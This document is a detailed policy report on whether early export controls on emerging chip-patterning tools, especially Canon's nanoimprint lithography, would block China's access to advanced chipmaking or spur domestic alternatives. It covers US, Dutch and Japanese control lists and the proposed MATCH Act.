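# Early export controls on immature chip-patterning technologies: do they block China or push it to build its own?

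## What is the EUV chokepoint, and what might get around it?

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest circuits on the most advanced computer chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Without them, Chinese firms struggle to make the chips that run modern artificial intelligence (AI). The leverage this gives the United States and its allies is the EUV chokepoint.

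There may be other ways to put fine circuits on silicon besides printing them with EUV light, though. Canon of Japan has a machine that stamps the circuit, and other firms and laboratories are working on electron beams, X-rays and materials that arrange themselves into patterns. None of these methods produces leading-edge processors in volume today. If one did, and China could buy it, the EUV chokepoint would matter much less.

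### How a chip gets its pattern

A chip is a stack of layers built on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Patterning forms the circuit shapes in each layer. In the usual process, a chip factory, or fab, lays down a film of material and coats it with a light-sensitive resin (the resist). It then shines light through optics that project a shrunken image of a master pattern (the mask) onto the resist. The fab develops the resist, etches away the material left bare, and begins the next layer. A wafer can spend up to six months in this cycle, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

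How small the shapes can be depends on a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers the other optical and process improvements that engineers can make. Immersion DUV lithography, the older deep-ultraviolet method, uses light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and a film of water under the lens, which raises the NA to about 1.35. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard machine has an NA of 0.33. With k₁ at 0.3, one exposure prints features of about 43 nm on the immersion machine and about 12 nm on the EUV machine. (Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for generations of chip technology, or nodes. They are not lengths that anyone could measure on the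 chip.)

EUV light is hard to work with because almost every material absorbs it, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, as Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, report in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but it took nearly two more decades to reach commercial chip production.

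Smaller transistors matter more for AI chips than for most others because they allow more calculation per chip and use less electricity per calculation, and AI developers buy enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the leading processors, now produces chips at the 2 nm node, while China's most advanced production is at about 7 nm. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that in 2026 China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies do. EUV accounts for only part of that gap. Fedasiuk and Torres also count memory chips and packaging as bottlenecks, though they think logic chips, which do the calculations, matter most.

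### The denial, and the older machines

*US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), an Optics.org article relaying a Reuters investigation, describes how American officials tried to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government had already licensed the shipment. Washington could have required its own licence if American parts had made up more than a quarter of the machine's value, but a US Commerce Department audit put the share below that, so American officials tried to persuade the Dutch instead. In July 2018 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House and reportedly received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch did not renew the licence, and most accounts date the block from 2019.

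The block seems to have held. In June 2026, ASML denied ever having shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The denial followed a report that the US Commerce Secretary feared a machine had reached the country.

China did get many immersion DUV machines. In multi-patterning, a fab splits a dense layer into two, three or four sparser patterns and prints them one after another, each slightly offset from the last. This lets it print finer patterns with these machines than the Rayleigh formula allows for one exposure. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7 nm chips made this way in 2022. The AI chips Huawei designs all depend on ASML's immersion machines, as Ball (2025) told a US congressional committee in *Export Control Loopholes*.

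Multi-patterning is expensive. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need repeated exposures. The American Enterprise Institute paper estimates that a Chinese fab spends one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also adds another chance of spoiling the wafer. For SMIC's 5 nm process, the paper cites an estimate of costs 40–50% above TSMC's, with as few as 20% of the chips usable. A firm selling phones on the open market could hardly sustain that, but Huawei and SMIC can because they have government support and no alternative.

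The allies have since tightened the rules on these older machines too. Dutch curbs on the more advanced immersion models took effect in September 2023, and a year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of two earlier models from the US (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). Some sales to China continue, but a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would end them and stop ASML from servicing chip machines in China. The bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

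How long the chokepoint lasts also depends on China's progress in building its own machines. A Chinese state-owned company has started producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, according to reports gathered in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not made working chips when Reuters revealed it in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

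Outside forecasters are more doubtful. Analysts at the bank UBS think a Chinese-made EUV tool is unlikely within a decade. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which extrapolates from ASML's history, puts commercial-scale use in the late 2030s. These dates differ partly because a few working chips and large-scale manufacturing are different milestones, and ASML took many years to get from one to the other. The timing matters because an alternative to EUV would be of little use to China if it has its own EUV machines in volume by the early 2030s, but could be very valuable if that takes until 2040.

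### The candidates

Nanoimprint lithography comes closest to being a commercial rival to EUV. The machine presses an engraved template into liquid resist, hardens the resist and lifts the template away. Because it has no projection optics, the wavelength of light does not limit how fine the pattern can be. Canon's *Nanoimprint Lithography* advertises patterns of 15 nm or smaller.

An electron-beam writer draws the pattern directly on the resist without a mask. It can draw extremely fine lines, but a single beam has to trace the whole wafer bit by bit, which is far too slow for mass production. Multi-beam machines divide the drawing among many beams, thousands in some designs.

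Other groups want to change the light source. Substrate, an American start-up, is trying to build a lithography system that uses X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light. Particle accelerators can also produce EUV light, using electrons moving at nearly the speed of light, and a project associated with Tsinghua University in Beijing has reportedly received money for a test site. The American firm xLight also plans to use an accelerator, but it would feed the light into ASML's scanners, so chipmakers would still need ASML. A new light source would also leave much to build, because a lithography machine needs mirrors, masks and a stage that moves the wafer with nanometre accuracy.

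In directed self-assembly, the fab coats the wafer with molecules made of two different plastics joined end to end. When heated, the two plastics separate as far as the bond between them allows, forming regular stripes or dots. A coarser guide pattern on the wafer determines where these form. Conventional lithography has to print that guide pattern, so self-assembly would extend what a DUV machine can do but would not replace it.

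### Overlay, defects and throughput

Besides printing fine lines in a laboratory, any of these methods must meet three requirements before a fab would build processors with it.

Overlay is the misalignment between one patterned layer and the layer beneath, measured in nanometres. A wire in one layer has to land on a contact in the layer below, and when both are only some tens of nanometres wide, a misalignment of a few nanometres can break the connection or join two wires that should be separate. Engineers have spent decades improving overlay in optical machines. A stamp adds mechanical problems because it touches the wafer, and Canon has used a laser to warm chosen spots on the wafer so that it stretches into line with the template.

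The larger a chip is, the more likely it is to contain a defect that stops it working. A standard approximation, which assumes that defects fall at random, puts the share of working chips at e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At one fatal defect per ten square centimetres, about 90% of one-square-centimetre chips work, but only about 45% of chips of eight square centimetres, which is about the size of the processor in a large AI accelerator. So a tool that is clean enough for small chips may be unusable for the large chips that export controls target. With nanoimprint, a particle caught between the template and the wafer can also damage the template, which then prints the same flaw repeatedly.

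Throughput is the number of wafers a machine can process in an hour. ASML's current mainstream EUV model handles 220. If a rival machine handled 20, a chipmaker would need eleven of them to match that output, plus the floor space and staff to run them. Working more slowly and carefully tends to improve the other two requirements, alignment and cleanliness. A vendor's best figures for overlay, defects and speed are therefore most informative when they come from the same run.

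China's use of multi-patterning suggests that the standard a patterning tool must meet depends on the chipmaker. TSMC would turn down a slow, wasteful tool, but a Chinese fab without access to EUV would compare it with quadruple exposures on an old DUV machine, which is easier to beat.

### How an export control works

Under an export control, a government lists items by their technical properties, such as a lithography machine's wavelength or overlay, and anyone who wants to ship a listed item abroad must first apply for a licence. Whether this amounts to a ban depends on the licensing policy. Officials may approve most applications, judge each on its merits, or start from a presumption of denial, under which an applicant should expect a refusal. Formally, exporting an EUV machine requires only a Dutch licence, but China has no EUV machines because the Dutch government does not grant licences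 to ship them there.

A licence requirement can cover every buyer in China or only named buyers, such as those on the American Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. Vendors lose fewer sales under named-buyer controls, because unlisted companies, such as a maker of simple chips for cars, can go on buying. But these controls are easier to evade. According to IAPS, Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to reach machines it could not buy under its own name. A government can also control by end use, requiring a licence whenever it has reason to think a machine will make advanced chips. It then has to find out what happens inside Chinese fabs, which American inspectors need the Chinese state's permission to inspect.

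Most of the relevant machines are Dutch or Japanese, so the reach of American law matters. More than forty countries coordinate their export-control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new entries. The United States can act alone through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A Japanese toolmaker that used American software to build a machine could need an American licence to ship it to China. The rule reaches much further than the quarter-of-value test that failed in 2018, which counted only American parts. It might well cover nanoimprint, because Canon developed its alignment technology with a subsidiary in the United States. Allies resent the rule as an intrusion, and even American Enterprise Institute analysts who favour much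 stricter controls want it kept as a last resort.

### Restricting a tool early

An early control restricts exports of a technology before anyone uses it to mass-produce advanced chips. The block on EUV exports to China narrowly misses this definition. ASML says the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019, the year most accounts say the block began, and by then large chipmakers had built their plans around the technology. Officials could see that EUV worked, but they would have to guess whether nanoimprint and the other candidates will. Governments have nonetheless already put some nanoimprint equipment on their control lists.

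Early controls aim at foreclosure, which means keeping a route to advanced chips closed to China, or delaying it, by putting foreign tools and know-how out of reach. The opposing risk is the spur effect, in which the restriction itself increases the money, demand or urgency behind China's own version. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made that argument against the MATCH Act in October 2026, warning that it would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a financial interest in making this argument, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, but it may be right.

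For the United States and its allies, restricting a rival to EUV before anyone knows whether it will work is a harder decision than restricting EUV was, because the drawbacks would come before any benefit. Blocking China's access helps only if the tool turns out to work, which may take ten years or never happen. Lost sales, quarrels with Japan and any added incentive for Chinese toolmakers would begin as soon as the rule took effect. But if the allies wait until a tool has been shown to work in a fab, China may already own the machines and employ people who know how to run them.

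## Which immature patterning tools are already controlled, and why?

In December 2024 the United States put strict export controls on nanoimprint machines, although no chipmaker yet used them to make leading-edge processors in volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most American export controls, imposed them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Older entries on the bureau's control list already covered imprint tools, electron-beam writers and X-ray machines, so early control is existing policy, and the disagreement is about how far to extend it.

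### The December 2024 entries

The rule has two entries for nanoimprint, which differ by overlay. The stricter one, 3B001.f.5, covers machines with an overlay better than 1.5 nm. Exporters need a licence to send these machines to any buyer in China. Officials apply a presumption of denial, but they decide case by case when the buyer falls outside the bureau's separate end-use rules on advanced chips and supercomputers.

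The other entry, 3B993.f.2, covers machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 4.0 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security put these in a new category for tools that can help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. It decided they did not justify a country-wide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the rule by the American research firm Rhodium Group, says the toughest rules for this category apply to sales to sixteen organisations connected with Huawei and SMIC. Even for those sales, the bureau will consider an application on its merits if an unrestricted foreign tool does the same job, unless it has set a harsher policy for the organisation concerned. This is a concession to foreign availability, the target's ability to get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the control.

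The bureau also uses the 1.5 nm overlay threshold for DUV scanners. To fall under the strict entry, a scanner must also be able to print features of 45 nm or smaller, which exporters calculate using the Rayleigh formula with k₁ set at 0.25. For an immersion scanner, the result is about 36 nm. A nanoimprint stamp has no wavelength or lens to put into the formula, so the strict nanoimprint entry relies on overlay alone.

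For scanners, the bureau also specifies how to measure overlay: by printing one layer on top of another that the same machine printed. The nanoimprint entry does not define a method, and its printed text omits the unit, though the bureau's explanation makes clear that it is nanometres. A fab would probably use nanoimprint for a few layers and optical machines for the rest, and a layer usually lines up less well with one from a different machine. The same nanoimprint tool could therefore fall on either side of the control threshold, depending on who measures its overlay and how.

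Neither entry, as the bureau describes them, has a threshold for defects or throughput, so a machine with excellent overlay counts as capable of making advanced chips even if it ruins most of the wafers. A defect threshold may be hard to set, because a vendor can list overlay on a data sheet, but the defect rate depends heavily on the fab that runs the machine. Still, the omission means the bureau restricted these tools for what they might become able to do.

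The rule also adds entries that restrict the software and technology for developing or producing nanoimprint machines, with an exemption for deemed exports (releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States). For the more accurate machines, the bureau widened its limits on how Americans may support Chinese chipmaking.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a foreign direct product rule for machines made abroad, which includes the stricter nanoimprint entry. A foreign machine can fall under the rule by containing a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. The bureau presumes that every chip has passed through at least one American tool, so practically any modern lithography machine would meet this condition. But exports from Japan are exempt, so Canon's shipments from its Japanese factories depend on Japanese law.

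### The bureau's reasons

The bureau discusses nanoimprint in only a few sentences, essentially saying that a machine with good enough overlay could produce advanced chips. Rhodium Group explains more of the strategic reasoning, describing nanoimprint as an unproven technology that could eventually give Chinese firms a way around the restrictions on DUV machines. On that view, a nanoimprint machine would be worth withholding even if it didn't match EUV.

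The general case for the rule is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that advanced chips support autonomous weapons, weapons design and mass surveillance, and that large AI models could help commanders by quickly sorting through huge amounts of information. The models might also make it easier for non-experts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons.

The bureau also treats China's drive for self-sufficiency as a reason for export controls. Chinese leaders want a chip industry that is "independent and controllable", meaning not reliant on foreign suppliers, and a world-class military by 2049. The bureau considers such a chip industry critical to the military goal, and concludes that the law authorises it to impede China's efforts to build one. It says China has responded to earlier restrictions by funding domestic toolmakers and building alternative factories, and cites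 this as a reason for further restrictions.

This argument is awkward if controls spur China to build its own tools, because China's response to one round of controls would then justify the next. The bureau's partial answer is that Chinese leaders had pursued self-sufficiency for decades before the current series of controls began in October 2022. But a foreign ban can still add money and urgency to that effort, and Rhodium Group thinks American controls have so far accelerated it.

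The argument for controls also seems weaker for nanoimprint than for established tools. Chinese fabs depend on foreign DUV machines, so cutting off supplies and repairs can reduce their output fairly soon. They do not depend on nanoimprint to make advanced processors, so restricting it only removes an option they might have wanted later.

### Older entries, and the confusion over nanoimprint

Entry 3B001.f.2 of the US control list covers imprint equipment that can produce features of 45 nm or smaller, and a note to the entry names nano-imprint tools. Press reports in 2023 described nanoimprint as not explicitly covered by export controls, which was true of the controls on advanced chipmaking that the United States had introduced since October 2022 but not of the whole list. The entry is already in an undated copy of the list in *Annex A*, a document from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor.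 That copy appears to date from before the October 2023 rules, because it contains a code that the bureau introduced in October 2022 and replaced a year later.

The older entry corresponds to one on the Wassenaar countries' jointly agreed list. It is uncertain when they added it, but the records narrow the range. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2005 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2006), which put that year's changes into American law, added nothing on imprint tools. The entry was probably in place by December 2015, because the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) records a new item two places below it in the numbering and no change to the imprint item itself.

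The older entry's licensing rule is milder than the 2024 entry's. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security said its general policy for items of this kind was to approve exports to countries such as China, case by case, when the items were for civilian use or would not add significantly to the buyer's military potential. A Chinese memory-chip maker might have hoped to pass that test, but under the 2024 entry it would be asking officials to make an exception.

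The old and new entries overlap. The older one has no overlay threshold, so a machine with 15 nm features and an overlay of 3 nm would apparently need a licence for any buyer in China. Yet in 2024 the bureau decided that a country-wide requirement was unwarranted for this kind of machine. It did not explain in the 2024 rule how to reconcile the two entries. An exporter would probably have to treat the older requirement as still in force.

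Several of the other candidates to replace EUV are on the American list too:

| Equipment | Entry | What brings it under control | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate nanoimprint | 3B001.f.5 | Overlay better than 1.5 nm | Country-wide, strict policy |
| Less accurate nanoimprint | 3B993.f.2 | Overlay of 1.5 to 4.0 nm | Narrower rules |
| Imprint tools generally | 3B001.f.2 | Features of 45 nm or smaller | Country-wide, older policy |
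| Imprint templates | 3B001.i | Design for chips that are themselves on the list | Country-wide, older policy |
| Electron-beam writers for wafers | 3B001.f.4 | Beam of 15 nm or narrower, or overlay error below 27 nm | Country-wide, older policy |
| X-ray steppers and scanners | 3B001.f.1 | Wavelength shorter than 193 nm | Country-wide, strict policy |

The Wassenaar countries added the electron-beam entry in 2015. Its overlay threshold is far looser than the one for nanoimprint, so it covers machines that would be useless for making advanced processors. The X-ray entry is broad enough to cover a machine like the one Substrate is trying to build. None of the lithography entries mentions directed self-assembly.

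Governments also restricted parts of EUV technology early. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) extended controls to masks for what it called "emerging" EUV lithography and to resists for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nm, a range that includes EUV light. These controls came six years before the first commercial chips made with ASML's EUV machines. The Wassenaar countries, including Russia, had agreed to the changes.

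The same rule removed some controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped a category of resists for X-rays because chipmakers did not use them, and a category of ion implanters (machines that fire charged atoms into silicon) because equivalent tools were easy to buy worldwide. So a government can withdraw an early control if chipmakers don't adopt the technology or the control stops working. The X-ray case shows how uncertain these judgements are, since investors are now funding X-ray lithography again. The new resist entry might still cover some of the resulting technology.

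### Japan's lists

Japan's lists matter more than these American entries for Canon's Japanese-made machines. As a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, Japan has committed to controlling everything on the shared list. An imprint machine that can make 45 nm features should therefore already need a Japanese licence for export to China. It is less clear whether Japan has added anything like the stricter 2024 American entry.

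Japan expanded its own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 and proposed another update in January 2025. *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025), a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the update as tightening restrictions on testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and semiconductors. The summary does not single out lithography. It remains unclear whether either of Japan's newer lists names nanoimprint, or whether Japanese officials would judge a Canon sale by strict rules or ordinary ones.

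### The legal test for emerging technologies

The U.S. government can control technologies at this early stage under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires it to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. The process also includes a public comment period.

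For nanoimprint, two of these considerations depend on Japan, because the leading vendor is Japanese and an American control would withhold little unless Japan had a similar one. The effect on American development is harder to judge. A control might protect the work of Canon's American subsidiary from Chinese competitors, but it could also reduce the sales that fund that work.

The December 2024 rule has a different legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it under its general powers in sections 1753 and 1754 of the Act, which did not require it to work through the section 1758 considerations before restricting nanoimprint. Another provision let the Bureau act without inviting comments first, though it accepted them afterwards until the end of January 2025.

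Advance consultation gives Chinese companies time to stockpile, which is a good reason to skip it. Rhodium Group expected a rush to buy advanced memory chips even in the one month between the rule's release and the date exporters had to comply. The danger was presumably smaller for nanoimprint, because Chinese fabs had no production lines that needed the machines, but even one machine could help a company that wanted to copy it.

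### The MATCH Act's definition

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to China. As introduced in April 2026, the bill covers chipmaking equipment within reach of American jurisdiction unless China or another "country of concern" already makes it in sufficient volumes and at comparable quality.

"Sufficient" means enough to meet 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern. To judge whether quality is comparable, officials would compare the Chinese tool with one from the company that has the largest share of the world market for tools with the same function. The quality would be comparable if an advanced chipmaker outside those countries would be at least as happy to use the Chinese tool for high-volume production, taking into account cost, throughput, reliability and precision.

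This works reasonably well for an established product. Officials can estimate how many etching machines Chinese fabs buy and compare Chinese-made machines with the market leader's. For nanoimprint, they would first have to decide what the tool's function is. If it is patterning advanced chips, the market leader is ASML, and nanoimprint would stay controlled until a Chinese nanoimprint tool could compete with EUV. If it is nanoimprint specifically, the leader would probably be Canon. The hypothetical chipmaker would then be choosing between Canon's tool and a Chinese one, and might want neither for high-volume production.

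The volume test also gives strange results when there is hardly any demand. Suppose the countries of concern together want four nanoimprint machines a year. A Chinese company could meet 75% of that demand by making three. That would satisfy the volume test, even though China would be nowhere near able to equip a large fab.

In most cases, however, the definition favours control, because it refers to what countries of concern can produce on the day the bill becomes law. A tool that nobody has built by then would automatically meet that condition, since no Chinese company would be making it. Read literally, the wording would also keep a tool under control after Chinese companies had caught up, though a later Congress or a generous interpretation could fix that.

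Nanoimprint would probably come under the bill anyway. The U.S. Senate text automatically covers all chipmaking equipment, materials and software that already need a licence for any destination in a country of concern. That includes the stricter nanoimprint entry and, on a plain reading, the older entries for imprint tools and electron-beam writers. The text also covers everything in category 3B993, where the bureau put the less accurate nanoimprint machines, unless officials decide a particular item fails the production test.

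The bill would require a policy of refusing licences for all of this equipment across China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate. This would largely erase the bureau's 2024 distinction between machines meant for advanced chips and those with legitimate uses in older ones. The bill would also bar exports of any item under American jurisdiction to Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. A Chinese firm trying to build its own nanoimprint machine could therefore lose access to foreign parts as well as to Canon's finished machine.

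## How close are the alternatives, and what would a ban withhold?

The most developed alternative to EUV is Canon's nanoimprint machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, which went on sale in October 2023. Memory-chip makers are testing it, but nobody makes leading-edge processors with it. Its templates wear out quickly, it leaves too many defects for large chips, and it doesn't align layers accurately enough. China has nanoimprint machines of its own, though they seem to be further behind.

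### How Canon's machine stamps a wafer

The machine patterns one rectangular field at a time, and a wafer has about a hundred fields. Resnick (2026), in *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, and SemiAnalysis's *Nanoimprint Lithography: Stop Saying It Will Replace EUV* (2025) describe five steps for each field. (Resnick works for Canon's American subsidiary, and SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm.)

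1. An inkjet head lays down droplets of liquid resist in a third of a second. It puts more resist where the template has more hollows to fill.
2. The machine lowers a transparent template into the droplets. Gas pressure bows the template slightly, so that its centre touches first and pushes excess resist outwards. Capillary action then draws the resist into the engraved pattern, so the template presses with less than a twentieth of atmospheric pressure.
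3. While the resist is still liquid, microscopes look through the template at alignment marks. The machine nudges template and wafer into line, and 16 small actuators push on the template to correct its shape.
4. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist.
5. The machine lifts the template away in less than a tenth of a second and moves to the next field.

The cycle takes about 1.3 seconds per field. With a hundred fields per wafer, plus roughly 10% for loading and measuring, each unit processes about 25 wafers an hour. Canon markets the units in clusters of four, which together process 100 an hour.

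Most of the difficulty comes from the template. An optical mask is four times the size of the circuit it prints, so a 20 nm flaw on the mask shrinks to 5 nm on the wafer. A nanoimprint template is the same size as the circuit, so the flaw prints at 20 nm, as the Chinese business site Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) explains. Templates are also slow to make from scratch, because an electron-beam writer needs at least eight hours to write a modern mask pattern. The template maker therefore writes one master, stamps copies from it, and stamps the working templates from those copies.

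### Canon's figures and what processors need

Canon says its nanoimprint machine can print lines fine enough for a 5 nm processor, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company was aiming for 2 nm. SemiAnalysis thinks nanoimprint could match or beat EUV in theory but sees no clear way for it to do so in a real fab.

The table compares Canon's figures, from Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* and Resnick's slides, with less favourable ones from SemiAnalysis and Tomohiro Iwaki, an engineer at the memory maker Micron. Iwaki's figures come from his 2024 talk, which the optics society SPIE summarised in *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*.

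| Measure | Canon | Outside view | Leading-edge processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest lines | 14 nm | About 20 nm (Iwaki) | About 12 nm in one EUV exposure |
| Overlay | 4 nm or better advertised, 2.1–2.4 nm measured | About four times too large (SemiAnalysis) | Roughly 1 nm |
| Random defects | Up to 0.03 per square centimetre | Still needed checking in 2024 (Iwaki) | Much lower for large chips |
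| Wafers per hour | No figure on its specification page | 25 per unit, 100 per cluster (SemiAnalysis) | 220 with EUV |
| Wafers per template or mask | About 2,000 | About 50 (SemiAnalysis) | More than 100,000 |

Line width is the smallest of these problems. Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), the Japanese company that makes templates for Canon's machine, has produced one with 10 nm lines. DNP (2025) called this equivalent to the 1.4 nm generation of processors and planned mass production for 2027. But a line on a template can have rough edges, and a rough wire may touch its neighbour. According to SemiAnalysis, Micron and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia have suggested that this roughness would force them to split patterns finer than 20 nm, as fabs already do with DUV machines. Nanoimprint would then lose part of its advantage, which is that one press can replace several exposures.

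#### Overlay, and the control thresholds

Resnick's overlay figures are for a nanoimprint layer stamped over one printed by an immersion DUV machine. Each is the average error plus three standard deviations, so nearly every point on the wafer has a smaller error. The average wafer was at 2.42 nm in one direction and 2.24 nm in the other, and the best was at 2.20 and 2.10 nm. On the one wafer that Resnick maps in detail, the worst point was off by more than 6 nm. The label on that map seems to date it to December 2021, so Canon may have improved since, but it was still presenting these results in March 2026.

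SemiAnalysis called the overlay four times too large. It was probably using the advertised 4 nm, which would put the requirement for processors at about 1 nm. By Resnick's measurements, the machine's overlay is a little over twice that. SemiAnalysis blames the design of Canon's machine, which has a single wafer stage and reads marks only at the corners of each field, while ASML's machines measure one wafer as they expose another and read ten times as many marks. SemiAnalysis thinks Canon could fix this, but perhaps only by rebuilding much of the machine.

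Nanoimprint is closer to being ready for memory chips than for processors. Critical layers in DRAM, the working memory that AI processors depend on, need an overlay of 2.1 to 2.8 nm when the lines shrink to 14 nm, according to *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues, 2024). Canon's measured figures already fall in that range, and Iwaki also thought the overlay was generally good enough for the tightest DRAM patterns. Memory is one of the bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips, so nanoimprint could help China make them even before it can print the processors.

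All of Canon's published figures put the machine under the looser of the two American entries from 2024, which covers overlay between 1.5 and 4.0 nm. The best figure is 1.8 nm, which Huxiu gives for two layers printed by the same machine. If officials measured overlay that way, the machine would fall under the strict entry after improving by just over 0.3 nm, compared with about 0.9 nm on its average wafer if they measured against a DUV layer. The older entry for imprint tools already applies to the current machine.

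#### Defects and worn templates

Over five months of test runs, Resnick recorded at most 0.03 random defects per square centimetre, mostly where resist had failed to fill the template or the pattern had collapsed. He considers this good enough to mass-produce 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage. Memory chips carry spare cells that can replace faulty ones, but processors have much less redundancy.

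If every defect were fatal, the yield formula for random defects implies that a layer with 0.03 defects per square centimetre would leave 79% of eight-square-centimetre AI processors working. Ten such layers would leave about 9%. Real yields would be better, because some defects are harmless and 0.03 was the worst reading. But the test pattern was only rows of lines more than 20 nm wide, and the critical layers of a processor are finer and more complicated.

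Particles can also damage the template. Canon's target is one added particle per 2,500 wafers, and Resnick reports that several of its machines now meet it.

The widest disagreement is about how long a template lasts. Resnick's slides give Canon's figure as 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. SemiAnalysis says customers who have tried the machine get about 50 wafers, which would take two hours at 25 wafers an hour. Inspecting a template would take about as long, so a fab would need one inspection machine for every imprint unit. Fabs could instead inspect the master and a sample of the copies, but working out how many to inspect could take months or years of experiments. SemiAnalysis sees no clear solution to template wear and thinks nanoimprint cannot compete with EUV without one.

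Even Canon's own figure may not be good enough for processors, because Canon appears to count a template as usable until it has added 0.1 defects per square centimetre. If all those defects were fatal, fewer than half of large AI processors would survive even one layer stamped near the end of the template's life.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a four-unit nanoimprint cluster costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, and that the patterning equipment would cost about a quarter as much per wafer, before counting templates. Canon claims the machine also uses about a tenth of the power. Such savings would give Micron and Kioxia good reason to want the machine to work, which makes their complaints about defects and template life more convincing. SemiAnalysis also had little motive to play the machine down, since it wants stricter controls on Japanese equipment. It thinks SMIC or Huawei might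 try nanoimprint despite its problems because they lack a better option.

### Who has the machine

Canon has been placing these machines with customers since at least 2017, when it announced a delivery of the same model, six years before the commercial launch (Canon, 2017). Canon's integrated report (2026) says a machine at Kioxia is there for mass-production verification and that several chipmakers are evaluating the technology for memory, logic and optical parts. Micron has also been running test wafers. Huxiu reports that the Korean memory maker SK hynix has a machine for tests on flash memory. Huxiu also says Canon's technology has entered high-volume production, but Canon's report describes only evaluation and verification.

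The Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium supported by the University of Texas at Austin, received a machine in September 2024. Canon (2024) said the institute would use it for research and prototypes.

Canon's chief executive has confirmed in an interview that export restrictions apply to sales to China, according to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025). It is less clear which restrictions apply. Japan widened its controls on chipmaking equipment again in March 2026, from 23 categories to 37, but according to Huxiu, the strictest list still has no separate entry for nanoimprint. Japanese officials may therefore be relying on the older imprint entry that Japan shares with the other Wassenaar countries.

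### China's own machines

Prinano, a start-up in Hangzhou, delivered a nanoimprint machine called the PL-SR to a Chinese customer in August 2025. Like Canon's machine, it jets the resist and stamps one field at a time. Prinano claims it can print lines narrower than 10 nm, compared with 14 nm for Canon's. The Chinese outlet ICsmart, whose report TrendForce relays, warned that this line width did not mean the machine could make 5 nm processors, and thought it better suited to flash memory. Its overlay and throughput were still open questions, according to van Gerven's *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* (2025).

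In June 2026 Prinano made a bolder claim about a different machine, the PL-AS. It said that, with its partner Shenzhen Litra Technology, it had validated mass production of photonic chips, which carry signals as light, at a tenth of the usual cost and without DUV lithography. Liu, in *Chinese start-up claims nanoimprint tech can mass-produce optical chips without ASML gear*, noted continuing debate about nanoimprint's volumes and yields and its value for other kinds of chip. Litra received the machine on 5 June, the day Prinano announced the result, so the claim probably rests on trial runs rather than a long production record.

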